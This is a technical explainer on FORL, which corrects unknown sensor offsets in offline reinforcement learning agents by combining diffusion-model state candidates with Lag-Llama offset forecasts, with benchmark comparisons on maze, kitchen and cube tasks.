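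Nguyen and Huynh also tested how much deliberate probing helps when few probes are allowed. In simulated machines with one weakened actuator, their method selects each probe by how much it reduces expected task loss relative to the interaction it requires. With at most two probes before a deadline, the method detected 19.8 per cent of the changes, compared with 9.0 per cent for randomly selected probes. With at most four, it detected 47.5 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent. These rates do not transfer to sensor offsets because the experiments involved actuator faults, but they show how much the choice of probe can matter.

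### Choosing actions for information

Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1998), in *Active Markov Localization for Mobile Robots*, measure how uncertain a robot is by the entropy of its belief,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when one position has all the probability and largest when every position is equally likely. Their robot chooses the action with the highest value of U − βC. Here U is the expected fall in entropy, C is the cost of the movement, and β sets how much the cost counts.

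The corridor example shows which actions U rewards. After three free moves, seven cells are equally likely, and the entropy is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. Another push right is blocked with probability 1/7. If it is blocked, no uncertainty remains; otherwise, six cells remain and the entropy is 2.58 bits. The expected entropy is therefore 2.22 bits, a fall of 0.59. A push left would succeed from all seven cells, so it would reveal nothing and its expected fall is zero, even if a goal-seeking policy would choose it.

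Looking only one move ahead is often not enough. In the example with two identical rooms, no single step inside a room has any expected benefit, even though leaving the room would resolve the ambiguity. Fox and colleagues had the same problem in a symmetric office corridor, where the robot had to enter one of the rooms to find out where it was. They therefore let it choose among distant target points instead of single motor commands.

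After about ten metres of random movement, the robot had six likely positions left. It drove to the end of the corridor, which reduced them to two, and then into a room where the furniture allowed it to identify the correct one. Active navigation succeeded in every one of more than 20 runs, while random wandering and wall following failed in all 10. This difference overstates the benefit of choosing actions by entropy, because it is partly due to the wandering routines being unable to get the robot through narrow doors.

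Another experiment in the same study separates the two effects better. The robot drove up and down a corridor whose only distinguishing feature was a box that its ultrasound sensors could detect and its laser could not. It could read one sensor at a time. When it chose among all sensors by expected entropy, it was certain of its position in less than 400 seconds. When it chose at random, it did not become certain during the experiment. With the laser alone, choosing by entropy was no better than choosing at random. Good choices can speed up identification only if some available action or sensor can distinguish the candidates.

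### What probing costs

Deliberate probing takes time away from the task. Suppose the goal in the ten-cell corridor is cell 5. A robot that knows its position needs 2.5 moves on average to get there from a random cell. A robot with an unknown offset can push right until a wall blocks it, then walk back to the goal. This takes an average of 4.5 free moves, one blocked move and five moves back, or 10.5 moves in total. The eight extra moves hardly matter in a 200-step episode, but in a ten-step episode the robot runs out of time from half of the starting cells.

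LaValle (2020), in *Solving the Active Localization Problem*, points out that a search program can jump between branches, while a robot has to drive to the place where a different branch begins. The robot can find its way there because it can keep coordinates relative to its starting point, even when it does not know how they fit onto the map. An offset position reading provides such coordinates. In LaValle's noise-free problem, the robot also never loses information by going back. The same is true with a constant offset, but not with one that changes during the episode.

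Finding the plan with the least travel is hard. A complete plan for a grid of n cells may need an action for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 sets of cells where the robot could be, which is 1,023 sets for the corridor and about 10³⁰ for a grid of 100 cells. In *Localization*, Tovey and Koenig (2010) proved that even with perfect sensors and movements, it is intrinsically difficult to localise a robot with close to the minimum travel distance. They see this as justifying the common shortcut of always going to the nearest place where the robot will learn something.

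An agent does not always need to know b, however. If it could be in either of two parallel corridors and should go north in both, it does not need to determine which one it is in until the routes diverge. In *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, Roy and Thrun plan for a robot to reach its goal with as little uncertainty as possible, instead of localising it first. They note that solving the full partially observable problem would be intractable for large state spaces.

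Sometimes a fixed routine is simpler than any plan. In the corridor, nine pushes to the right always leave the robot in cell 10, wherever it started, so the offset is the reading minus 10. *Basic Nondeterministic Examples* uses the same method to bring a robot with unpredictable movements and no sensors into a known corner.

Such a push is harmless in simulation but can damage a real arm. It also fits poorly with offline reinforcement learning. If skilled operators or planners collected the data, it may contain few collisions, and common offline methods keep the policy close to recorded behaviour. The agent will then seldom choose a push that would reveal the offset, and if it hits a wall by accident, it may have too few recorded collisions to work out which wall it hit.

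## Generating candidate states with a diffusion model

An agent that knew the transition probabilities could compute its belief about the offset exactly. FORL's agent has only a set of recorded transitions, so Ada and colleagues train a diffusion model, FORL-DM, that takes an action-effect sequence and returns samples of where the robot might be. In the full method, a forecast of the offset helps to choose among the samples. FORL-DM can also work alone, in which case the agent never learns a true past offset.

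### Training on data without offsets

The model learns the distribution p(sₜ | τ), where sₜ is the true state and τ contains the w actions before it, each paired with the change in state that followed. Each training update uses a recorded state sₜ with at least w steps before it, and takes τ from those steps. The program mixes noise ε into sₜ to produce zₙ, where n is the diffusion step, then adjusts the network to reduce ‖ε − ε̂(zₙ, τ, n)‖², the squared error of its noise estimate.

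Ada and colleagues run up to 300,000 such steps, each on a batch of 128 examples. The examples contain no offsets and do not need to, because τ is the same with or without one. Engineers therefore do not have to guess the size or pattern of future offsets. Training also uses no rewards, and one trained model can work with different policies for the same task.

The network is a temporal U-Net, which processes the sequence at several time scales. Ada and colleagues do not assume that the engineers know in advance which readings will be wrong, so the network outputs the whole state in the mazes and the cube task, even though the maze offsets affect only two coordinates.

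| Task | Window length w | Denoising steps N |
|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 128 | 20 |
| maze2d-large | 128 | 10 |
| Three D4RL ant mazes | 256 | 10 |
| kitchen-complete | 32 | 10 |
| OGBench ant maze | 256 | 20 |
| cube-single-play | 64 | 20 |

They chose these settings by the noise-prediction loss on validation data, again without offsets, so the test offsets had no influence on the choice.

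Ten or 20 denoising steps are few for a diffusion model. The noise schedule makes this possible by taking larger steps when there are fewer of them:

αₙ = exp(−[0.1/N + 9.9(2n − 1)/(2N²)]).

Multiplying α₁ through α_N adds their exponents. The odd numbers from 1 to 2N − 1 sum to N², so the product is e^(−5.05) ≈ 0.006 for every N. Sampling therefore starts from almost pure noise with either setting.

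Once the window is full, the model draws 50 candidate states at every step of the episode. It denoises them in parallel, which takes 10 or 20 passes through the network, plus the 10 that the diffusion policy needs to choose an action. The exact number of candidates seems to matter little. Average scores in the five D4RL mazes were similar with 32, though Ada and colleagues ran this check on versions of the method that also use a forecast.

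### Why the model does not average the four regions

In an example by Ada and colleagues, the agent moves north for three steps and then hits a wall. The samples from FORL-DM cluster in the four regions that lie south of a wall and are consistent with this movement.

For example, if the four regions were at (1, 4), (7, 4), (3, 8) and (9, 8) in metres and were equally likely, a network trained to output one position with the smallest squared error would output their mean, (5, 6). The collision has already ruled out this position because it is not immediately south of any of the four walls.

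The diffusion model's loss is a squared error too, so one might expect it to average as well. It does at first. Take a simpler case in one dimension, with two equally likely positions at −1 and 1. From a noisy value z, the estimate of the clean position with the smallest expected squared error is

tanh( √ᾱₙ · z / (1 − ᾱₙ) ).

With N = 10 and z = 0.5, this gives 0.04 at n = 10, 0.35 at n = 5 and 1.00 at n = 1. When z is almost pure noise, it contains hardly any information about which position it came from, so the best estimate is close to the midpoint. As the noise decreases, a value of 0.5 becomes far more likely to have come from 1 than from −1. The early random draws determine which position a sample approaches, and the later steps move it the rest of the way there. A batch of 50 samples will usually contain both positions and almost nothing in between.

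In the example with four regions, giving the policy one random candidate instead of the average exactly doubles the mean squared error. The average is wrong by 2.8 to 4.5 metres, depending on where the robot is, while the candidate is right one time in four and otherwise wrong by 4.5 to 8.9 metres. But if the robot has to know its position to within half a metre to get through an opening, only the candidate can be accurate enough.

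Measured errors show the same pattern. In the maze2d-large test where raw readings had a mean error of 5.51 units, FORL-DM's mean error was 3.68 units. Its errors ranged from 0.01 to 9.94, so some samples landed almost exactly on the true state and others far from it.

### Waiting for the window to fill

Four steps of evidence are enough in the wall example, but the network needs a full window and is not trained on shorter ones. The model therefore has no usable input for the first 128 steps in maze2d, 256 in the ant mazes, 64 in the cube task and 32 in the kitchen. Waiting 128 steps takes up about a fifth of a 600-step episode, and waiting 256 steps takes up about a quarter of a 1,000-step episode.

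The validation loss measures how well the network predicts the noise once it has a full window, not how long a robot has to act without an estimate. Ada and colleagues also tried only a few window lengths, 128 and 256 steps for the mazes and 32 and 64 for the two arm tasks. A much shorter window might do better over a whole episode even if its estimates were less precise.

During the wait, the full method subtracts the mean forecast from the readings. Ada and colleagues do not specify what FORL-DM, which has no forecast, does during these steps, and their pseudocode describes only the version with one. At least two options are obvious, and both have drawbacks.

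If the agent acted on raw readings until the window was full, it would begin every episode with an uncorrected policy and could spend most of the wait pushing against a wall. A window of 128 failed pushes north would also do little to locate the agent, because it fits any position just south of a wall. The three free moves in the earlier example at least required open floor to the south.

Alternatively, the agent could fill the missing entries with zeros and start sampling immediately. The network's input would then resemble that of a robot that had stood still for a long time without trying to move. Such inputs may be rare in the recorded data, so the early candidates could fall anywhere in the state space.

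This gap in the description makes the results harder to reproduce, because the scores without past offsets depend partly on how the agent behaves before it has any candidates.

### Scores without past offsets

Ada and colleagues tested FORL-DM alone by giving a Diffusion Q-learning policy the state predicted by the diffusion model. The table shows averages over the five sets of offsets, with the lowest and highest set averages in brackets.

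| Task | Uncorrected policy | FORL-DM |
|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 10.0 (−2.3 to 30.2) | 57.1 (52.8 to 60.5) |
| maze2d-large | 3.5 (−2.1 to 16.2) | 9.8 (7.4 to 13.4) |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 16.1 (5.8 to 24.2) | 53.6 (48.7 to 56.7) |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 18.9 (10.0 to 31.0) | 5.0 (3.3 to 6.7) |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 6.0 (2.5 to 11.0) | 11.7 (8.7 to 15.0) |
| Average | 10.9 | 27.4 |

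They report an improvement of 151.4 per cent, a factor of about two and a half, which matches the two averages in the last row apart from rounding. All of that improvement comes from maze2d-medium and the smallest ant maze. The average over the other three tasks falls slightly, from 9.5 to 8.8, and the score on antmaze-medium drops by almost three quarters.

Even on maze2d-medium, the policy still scores far below the roughly 152 it reaches with correct readings. FORL-DM recovers about a third of the score lost to the offsets there, and only about 3 per cent on maze2d-large. On the cube task, FORL-DM raises the score of Flow Q-learning from 0.1 to 5.0, compared with 97 without offsets.

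Still, the overall average is close to the 28.7 that the same policy reaches in these mazes by subtracting a forecast. Unlike the forecast, FORL-DM doesn't require a list of true past offsets. This is an advantage for a robot whose offsets nobody measures, at least in the two mazes where the method works.

The comparison on maze2d-large also shows that average error is a poor guide to performance, perhaps because an estimate that is sometimes exactly right can be more useful than one that is always off by a unit or two. In the one test with published errors, the forecast's mean error was 1.76 units, less than half of FORL-DM's. But over all five sets of offsets, the forecast scored 7.1 and FORL-DM scored 9.8.

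It is not clear why FORL-DM fails on antmaze-medium. The shape of the maze cannot be the whole reason, because maze2d-medium has the same layout and is one of the method's two successes. The ant is harder to control than the ball in maze2d, and its recorded routes cover the maze less evenly. The ant may also need to keep going in one direction for a while to make progress, which is difficult if its estimated position jumps between corridors.

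One result supports this last explanation. Using a forecast to help choose among the candidates gives a score of 48.7 on antmaze-medium, compared with 42.1 for the forecast alone. The candidates therefore probably include the right region often enough to be useful, and the problem comes from acting on a single draw.

The ranges in the FORL-DM column are narrow because the model's input does not depend on b. If the policy acts only on the model's output, its actions do not depend on b either, so the agent should behave the same under every offset, apart from chance.

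This independence helps when offsets are large but can hurt when they are small. On maze2d-medium, an agent using FORL-DM would presumably still score only about 57 with a perfect sensor, because it replaces a correct position reading with a guess. The method is worth using alone only when its guesses are more accurate than the raw readings, which was true for most of the very large offsets in the benchmark but is unlikely for calibration errors of a degree or two.

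### Pooling the implied offsets

Each candidate state implies an offset, namely the reading minus the candidate. The true offset is constant within an episode, so it seems natural to collect these implied offsets and combine them into one estimate. Ada and colleagues tried four ways of doing so on maze2d-medium:

- A median filter looks at the implied offsets from one step and works from their median in each coordinate.
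- RANSAC (random sample consensus) picks an implied offset at random, counts how many others lie within a threshold of it, and repeats this several times. It then averages the largest group it found.
- A running mean for each episode averages the implied offsets since the episode began.
- A global running mean averages them over all steps of all episodes so far.

All four did worse on average than using a single sample at each step, which scored 57.1. The median filter averaged 45.6, the running mean for each episode 45.5 and the global running mean 42.9. These are still well above the uncorrected policy's 10.0. Standard deviations across seeds were mostly 10 to 25 points, so the ranking is uncertain for any one set of offsets.

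The median is a good defence against a few outliers around one true peak, but the belief here has several peaks. In the made-up example with four regions, suppose that 20 of the 50 candidates are at (1, 4), where the robot really is, and ten are at each of the other three. The median eastward coordinate is 3 and the median northward coordinate is 4. The filter would therefore place the robot at (3, 4), which is in none of the regions, even though the correct region has twice as many candidates as any other.

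RANSAC would find the right group in this case. But when the region with the most samples is wrong, RANSAC will choose it repeatedly, while a policy that acts on single samples will occasionally get the right position and may move far enough to collect better evidence. This could explain why RANSAC did worse, but no one has published a test of this explanation.

A running mean also handles multiple peaks poorly. If two regions 10 metres apart are equally likely, averaging more samples moves the estimate closer to the midpoint, 5 metres from both. Each step's candidates also add little new evidence, because successive windows in maze2d share 127 of their 128 pairs.

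The global mean has the additional problem of mixing episodes with different offsets. It did best on exchange rates, where it scored 48.3 and the per-episode mean scored 24.2. Exchange rates usually change little from one day to the next, so pooling across episodes may have done less harm there than with electricity use. On one of the electricity datasets, the per-episode mean scored 61.7 and the global mean scored 41.8.

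That range, from 24.2 to 61.7, is surprisingly wide for the running mean that restarts in each episode. If every reading is 2 metres too high, every implied offset rises by 2 metres, and so does their mean. Subtracting the mean from the reading should remove the difference, so the scores should vary as little between sets as those of FORL-DM. The range may arise because Ada and colleagues reset the running mean to zero at the start of each episode. If the agent subtracts this zero until the first candidates arrive, it acts on raw readings for 128 steps, and the offset affects where it ends up. The sets may also have differed by chance in their starting positions.

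### What an exact filter would do differently

FORL-DM recomputes its approximation of the belief over the state at every step, using only the last w pairs. An exact filter would instead carry the belief forward from one step to the next.

Forgetting does the most harm after the robot has reached its goal. Suppose the ball in maze2d hits a wall that reveals its position, then reaches the goal 60 steps later and stops. An exact filter would retain the offset for the rest of the episode. In FORL-DM, the collision drops out of the window after 128 steps. After another 60 steps, the window shows only a ball at rest, which is consistent with almost any position. The candidates may then spread over the maze, and the policy may drive the ball away from the goal. In practice, small movements around the goal would provide some evidence of the offset, but far less than the collision did.

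A longer window would keep each transition for longer but also lengthen the wait at the start. The exact filter avoids this trade-off because it can use its first transition immediately and never has to discard it.

FORL-DM also does not require successive estimates to agree on one offset. If two regions 10 metres apart are equally likely and the model draws a fresh sample at each step, the chance that ten samples in a row come from the same region is about 0.2 per cent. The implied offset will therefore keep jumping by 10 metres, although the true offset is constant. If the policy should go east from one region and west from the other, the robot may move back and forth without making progress. The jumps can help a robot that is stuck at a wall, because it will eventually try another direction. An exact filter could also sample from its belief, but it could keep one sampled offset until the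 evidence contradicted it.

The model uses only changes in the readings, so it also does not use their absolute values. If the sensor reads 14 metres in a 10-metre maze, the offset must be at least 4 metres. But the model can return a candidate at 2 metres, which would require an offset of 12 metres, even when the engineers know that offsets never exceed 5.

A less visible difference comes from the training data. In an exact filter, the agent's choice of action is not evidence about its position. In the recorded data it can be, because whoever chose the actions could see the true state. If that behaviour depended only on the state, the distribution that the model learns for a state s at the beginning of the window is

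p(s | τ) ∝ d(s) · ∏ π_D(aₖ | sₖ) · T(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ),

where d(s) is how often the data contain s at that point, and π_D is the recorded behaviour. The later states follow from s and the observed changes. The exact filter has no factors π_D.

These factors can mislead the agent at test time. Suppose each action has the same effect in two corridors, A and B. In the recorded data, the robot pushed east with probability 0.6 at each step in corridor A and 0.5 in corridor B. If both corridors were equally likely at first, ten pushes east make the odds 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 86 per cent. But the test policy may have pushed east only because an earlier candidate placed the robot in A. If that candidate was wrong, the robot will still tend to act as the recorded robot did in A, and the model will count those actions as further evidence for A. A collision can break this feedback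 loop if the data contain enough collisions for the model to interpret it.

One could avoid this by learning only the transition probabilities from the data and using them in a filter over the offset b. Such a filter would keep old evidence and maintain a single offset, but it would need accurate predictions near walls, where small errors in a learned model matter most. Ada and colleagues do not include such a filter in their comparison, so it is unknown how much of the remaining loss on maze2d-large or antmaze-medium comes from FORL-DM's approximations and how much from the robot's movements revealing too little about the offset.

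## Forecasting the offset and combining the forecast with candidate states

The robot's movements are often consistent with several regions where it could be, and a rough idea of the offset can help choose between them. Suppose the sensor reads 12 metres and the candidate states are near 2 and 7 metres, so the offset is about 10 or about 5. If recent offsets have all been between 3 and 6 metres, 7 is the better guess. The full version of FORL uses past offsets in this way. It assumes that the true offset of each past episode becomes available after a delay, as in the overhead camera example.

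### How Lag-Llama forecasts an offset

FORL's forecaster is a neural network called Lag-Llama. Rasul, Ashok and colleagues (2023) trained this network, which has about 2.4 million parameters, on nearly 8,000 time series from fields such as energy, transport and air quality. They designed it for zero-shot forecasting, which means forecasting a new series without further training.

The network predicts the next value of a series from the date and time and from earlier values at fixed distances in the past, called lags. The program first subtracts the median of recent values and divides by their interquartile range, which puts large and small series on a similar scale. The network outputs the centre, width and tail thickness of a Student's t-distribution for the next value. The program draws a value from this distribution, adds it to the end of the series and predicts the next one. Repeating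 this P times gives one possible future for the next P episodes, and starting again gives another. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) points out that errors can build up over long horizons when a model predicts one step at a time.

Lag-Llama handles a single series, so Ada and colleagues forecast each state dimension separately. In the maze, one forecast covers the eastward offset and another the northward offset. If a twisted sensor mount caused both offsets, neither forecast would use the connection between them.

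All sampling happens before the block of P episodes begins, so the agent has a fixed set of l sampled offsets per dimension for each episode. Subtracting them from a reading gives l forecast states. Until the diffusion model has a full window of actions and effects, the policy acts on the reading minus the average of the sampled offsets.

The term "zero-shot" applies only loosely to four of the benchmark's five sets of offsets, because Lag-Llama was trained on data from the same sources. Ada and colleagues label the sets A to E. Set A is Australian electricity demand, B, C and D are versions of the same records of customers' electricity use, and E is exchange rates, which were new to the network. According to Rasul and colleagues, the training data included both the Australian series and an hourly version of the customers' records. They trained only on the earlier part of each series, so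 the network may never have received the values used as test offsets.

Lag-Llama is also no longer a strong forecaster. GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard, divides each model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier (*Moirai 2.0*, 2025). *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) lists a relative error of 1.228 for Lag-Llama's single-value forecasts, so their error was about 23 per cent higher than the naive forecast's. Its predicted distributions did better, at 0.880. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a newer model, TimesFM 3.0, ranks first on most measures, and all the pretrained models in the comparison beat the baseline on short forecasts. FORL could use any forecaster that produces samples, so its published scores may understate what the approach can now achieve.

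### Dimension-wise Closest Match

At every step after the window has filled, the agent has 50 candidate states from the diffusion model and l forecast states. FORL combines them by a rule called Dimension-wise Closest Match. Let x₁, …, x_k be the candidates and y₁, …, y_l the forecast states. In each dimension d, the rule finds the forecast state whose coordinate is nearest to that of any candidate:

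j*(d) = argmin over j of [ min over i of |xᵢ,d − yⱼ,d| ].

The state estimate takes its coordinate d from that forecast state, so z_d = y_{j*(d),d}.

For example, suppose the sensor reads 12 metres northward and the sampled offsets are 3.0, 3.5 and 4.9 metres. Subtracting them gives forecast states of 9.0, 8.5 and 7.1. If the candidates are 2.0, 2.1, 6.8 and 7.0, the closest forecast state and candidate are 7.1 and 7.0, so the estimate is 7.1. Averaging the forecast states without using the candidates would have given 8.2.

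The estimate is always one of the forecast's samples, and the candidates only determine which one. This limits how far the estimate can jump, because it stays within the range of the sampled offsets. A policy that acts on single candidates may instead receive positions 10 metres apart at successive steps. But if every sampled offset is wrong by at least 2 metres, every estimate is too, even when the candidates locate the robot precisely.

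### Why the closest pair follows the product of two densities

The rule looks crude, but with many samples it approximates a sensible calculation. In one dimension, let f be the density of the candidates and g that of the forecast states. A forecast state falls in a short interval of length dz around z with probability g(z)dz. A given candidate lies within a small distance h of it with probability of about 2h · f(z). There are k · l pairs, so the expected number of pairs in this interval that are closer than h is about

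2h · k · l · f(z) · g(z) · dz.

If we reduce h until only one pair is left, that pair's position has a density proportional to f(z) · g(z), because h is the same everywhere. Ada and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 samples from a toy problem.

Multiplying the densities also follows from Bayes' rule if the offset is independent of the robot's position and motion. Suppose half the candidates lie around 2 metres and half around 7, each group with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the forecast states are centred on 8.2 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The product peaks at 7.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.29 metres. It has almost no weight near 2 metres because of the forecast, while most of its precision comes from the candidates. In FORL, the quality of the result depends on both densities, and the diffusion model's density depends partly on how often each place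 appears in the recorded data.

The approximation holds only if the two densities overlap enough. With 50 candidates, 100 forecast states and an overlap ∫f(z)g(z)dz of 0.1 per metre, about 1,000h pairs are closer than h metres, so the closest pair is typically a millimetre apart. If the overlap is 10,000 times smaller, the same formula gives 10 metres, far too large for the argument to hold. The rule then returns the forecast state nearest to the candidates, which is usually at the edge of the forecast.

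### Coordinates from different candidates

Because the rule treats each dimension separately, it can combine coordinates that do not belong together. In an invented example, the candidates are (1, 1) and (5, 5), and the forecast states are (1.1, 3) and (3, 4.9). The forecast value closest to a candidate is 1.1 in the first dimension (0.1 from 1) and 4.9 in the second (0.1 from 5). The estimate is therefore (1.1, 4.9), which is about 3.9 units from both candidates and might be inside a wall.

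The error comes from matching one coordinate to the first candidate and the other to the second. This can happen only if the forecast is broad enough to reach several regions. If the forecast is narrow, usually only one region is close, and both coordinates match it. Combining coordinates from two forecast states does not cause the error, because Lag-Llama draws the coordinates independently.

### Scores of the full method

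The table compares full FORL with the forecast alone. The policy is Flow Q-learning for the last two tasks and Diffusion Q-learning for the others. The last column shows how much FORL recovers of the score lost to the offsets, calculated with the same clean scores from other studies as before.

| Task | Forecast alone | Full FORL | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 37.2 | 74.1 | 45% |
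| maze2d-large | 7.1 | 38.8 | 19% |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 44.9 | 75.1 | – |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 42.1 | 48.7 | 47% |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 12.0 | 34.6 | 44% |
| kitchen-complete | 18.1 | 21.3 | 11% |
| cube-single-play | 5.2 | 45.7 | 47% |
| antmaze-large-navigate | 21.2 | 42.2 | 44% |
| Average | 23.5 | 47.6 | |

FORL has the higher average on every task and doubles the score overall. It also scores much higher than the forecast or the diffusion model alone. On the cube task, for example, the forecast scores 5.2 and the diffusion model 5.0, but together they reach 45.7. FORL still recovers less than half of the lost score on every task with a clean score for comparison.

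The kitchen is the weakest case. Neither the forecast nor FORL improves much on the uncorrected score of 13.8, and with the exchange-rate offsets FORL scores 10.3, below the uncorrected policy's 18.5. This may be because the arm's base joint turns about a vertical axis, which makes that joint's offset hard to infer from the arm's free movements.

When Ada and colleagues scaled the offsets down, FORL's average score in the mazes changed gradually, without the sharp drop of the uncorrected policy. With no offsets, FORL matched the ordinary policy. That test is easy if the history contains only zeros, because the forecaster should predict zero and the state estimate would equal the sensor reading. A sensor that becomes accurate after a long run of errors would be harder to handle.

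### Other ways of combining the two sources

Ada and colleagues compared closest match with four alternatives. Density weighting estimates a smooth density of the candidates in each dimension. It weights each forecast state by the product of these densities at the state's coordinates, then returns the weighted average of the forecast states. The other three rules each return a candidate. One fits a normal distribution to the forecast states and picks the most likely candidate, another picks the candidate closest to the mean forecast, and the third picks the candidate closest to the median forecast.

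| Task | Closest match | Density weighting | Most likely candidate | Candidate nearest the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 74.1 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 44.6 |
| maze2d-large | 38.8 | 16.2 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 75.1 | 78.2 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 48.7 | 57.1 | 34.8 | 32.6 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 34.6 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Average of the mazes | 54.3 | 51.5 | 37.7 | 37.4 |
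| cube-single-play | 45.7 | 8.2 | 22.3 | – |

Density weighting beats closest match on three of the five mazes, but by more than a few points only on antmaze-medium. Its overall average is lower because of maze2d-large. Using the median forecast instead of the mean makes little difference and gives an average of 38.7 over the mazes.

Whether a rule returns a forecast state or a candidate seems to matter most. The two rules that return forecast states average above 50 in the mazes, while the three that return candidates average below 40 and do worse than the forecast alone on antmaze-medium. These three do worse even though they avoid closest match's weakness of combining coordinates from different candidates, so that weakness probably did little harm in these mazes. However, they can choose a distant region when the forecast is biased. In the maze2d-large test with published errors, the most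 likely candidate was wrong by 2.05 units on average and 9.33 at worst, compared with 0.87 and 2.40 for closest match.

Density weighting collapses on the cube task, possibly because it multiplies densities over many dimensions. If a forecast state has an even chance of landing where candidates are common in each of the 17 offset dimensions, only one draw in 131,072 will do so in all of them. Nearly every weight is then close to zero. When the weights sum to almost zero, the rule falls back on the mean forecast. Closest match does not need this fallback and has no bandwidth to set, which Ada and colleagues present as practical advantages. It can also use a good sample in one dimension even if the same forecast state is far off in another.

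### Changing the policy

The table shows how FORL performs with different policies in the two maze2d tasks.

| Policy | Medium, forecast alone | Medium, FORL | Large, forecast alone | Large, FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Q-learning | 37.2 | 74.1 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| TD3+BC | 15.5 | 25.8 | 8.9 | 34.4 |
| IQL | 17.4 | 29.5 | 10.7 | 29.1 |
| RORL | 62.8 | 97.0 | 21.6 | 71.9 |

RORL gains the most in the large maze, where FORL raises its score from 2.8 with raw readings to 71.9. RORL may handle the errors that remain after correction better than the original offsets. The remaining errors are smaller and vary during the episode because the agent draws new candidates at every step, which makes them more like the noise RORL was designed for. But an average error of nearly 1 unit is far larger than RORL's smoothing radius, and no one has tested this explanation.

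IQL's low scores are partly due to the policy itself. On maze2d-medium, IQL scores 29.5 with FORL, not far below its published score of 34.9 with correct readings. On antmaze-medium, however, it scores 17.0 with FORL and 16.5 with the forecast alone, compared with 70.0 with correct readings.

Correcting the readings can also make a policy worse. On maze2d-medium with the Australian offsets, RORL scored 80.7 without correction, 57.9 with the forecast and 52.7 with FORL. TD3+BC fell from 37.4 to 22.1 with FORL, and IQL from 39.5 to 19.5. Only Diffusion Q-learning improved, from 30.2 to 63.3. These offsets do unusually little harm to uncorrected policies in this maze, perhaps because they often push the ball in a useful direction. An imperfect correction removes that advantage and still leaves some error in the readings.

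### How the gain depends on the forecast

Ada and colleagues also measured the average distance between the true and estimated states in the maze2d tasks and D4RL ant mazes. The scores in the table below are averages over the same five tasks, with Diffusion Q-learning.

| Offsets | Error, forecast alone | Error, FORL | Reduction | Score, forecast alone | Score, FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Australian demand) | 4.56 | 3.32 | 27.0% | 25.0 | 50.0 |
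| B (electricity use) | 3.66 | 2.29 | 37.4% | 32.9 | 55.6 |
| C (electricity use) | 3.00 | 2.69 | 10.2% | 38.8 | 59.5 |
| D (electricity use) | 4.29 | 1.87 | 56.5% | 26.6 | 69.7 |
| E (exchange rates) | 5.45 | 5.21 | 4.3% | 20.0 | 36.5 |

The candidates helped least with the best forecast (C) and the worst (E). They helped most with D, where the forecast alone had a fairly large error but FORL had the smallest error and the highest score. This pattern fits the way closest match works. If the mean forecast is already good, there is little to correct, and if all the sampled offsets are far from the truth, there is no good one to select. If the mean is poor but some samples are close to the truth, the candidates can help identify them.

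The last case may explain the exchange-rate results, and exchange rates were also the only series new to Lag-Llama. Better forecasters might not help much there. Rasul and colleagues measured error by comparing the predicted distribution with the outcome. On exchange rates, Lag-Llama's error was 0.011, and the best models trained specifically for that series reached 0.008. The gap was much wider on Australian electricity demand, where Lag-Llama's error was 0.087 and the best specialised model's was 0.032. A specialised forecaster would therefore have more room to improve FORL's results with set A.

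A small reduction in average error can still raise the score considerably. With the exchange-rate offsets on maze2d-medium, FORL scored 51.2, compared with 8.7 for the forecast alone, perhaps because FORL's changing estimates can free a ball stuck at a wall.

### Histories built from the agent's own estimates

If nobody reveals past offsets, the diffusion model can estimate the offsets of earlier episodes, and Lag-Llama can forecast the coming ones from those estimates. The agent can then subtract the forecast or combine it with new candidates by closest match. Ada and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which draws offsets from a normal distribution around the previous episode's median estimate and then applies closest match.

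| Task | Forecast from estimates | The same, with closest match | Previous median, with closest match | Diffusion model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 27.1 | 35.4 | 24.0 | 57.1 |
| maze2d-large | 2.4 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 27.1 | 48.1 | 23.6 | 53.6 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 20.7 | 33.7 | 28.2 | 5.0 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 9.2 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 11.7 |
| Average | 17.3 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 27.4 |

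Adding the self-generated offset history to the diffusion model leaves the average score almost unchanged. It greatly improves the score on antmaze-medium, where acting on single candidates fails, but lowers it by over 20 points on maze2d-medium. With the true offset history, full FORL averages 54.3 over these tasks, so about half of its score depends on having measurements of past offsets.

A history of estimated offsets is less useful because its errors persist. If the diffusion model places the robot in the wrong one of two regions 10 metres apart, the history contains an offset that is wrong by 10 metres. The forecaster treats that offset as correct and may predict similar offsets. Closest match can then select only among samples near the wrong offset.

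The previous-median method relies on a single estimate of the offset, so its score can vary widely with the data the offsets come from. On maze2d-medium, it scored 64.1 with one set of electricity records and −2.6 with another. On antmaze-medium, it scored 55.0 with the Australian offsets and 0.0 with the exchange-rate offsets.

### Offsets that change during an episode

In the test by Ada and colleagues with offsets that changed every 50 steps, the agent received the true values after each episode ended.

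| Task | Uncorrected | Diffusion model alone | Forecast alone | Full FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 8.7 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 73.3 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 38.7 | 51.2 | 69.3 | 80.8 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 17.2 | 24.6 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 21.0 | 37.6 |

When the offset changes within an episode, FORL scores about as well as with constant offsets, and slightly better in the ant mazes. The forecast alone does better on all four tasks. Each forecast now has to cover only the changes within one episode, about 12 in a 600-step episode and 20 in a 1,000-step one, and the agent is less likely to spend an entire episode with the same bad forecast. The higher scores therefore do not mean that changing offsets are easier to correct.

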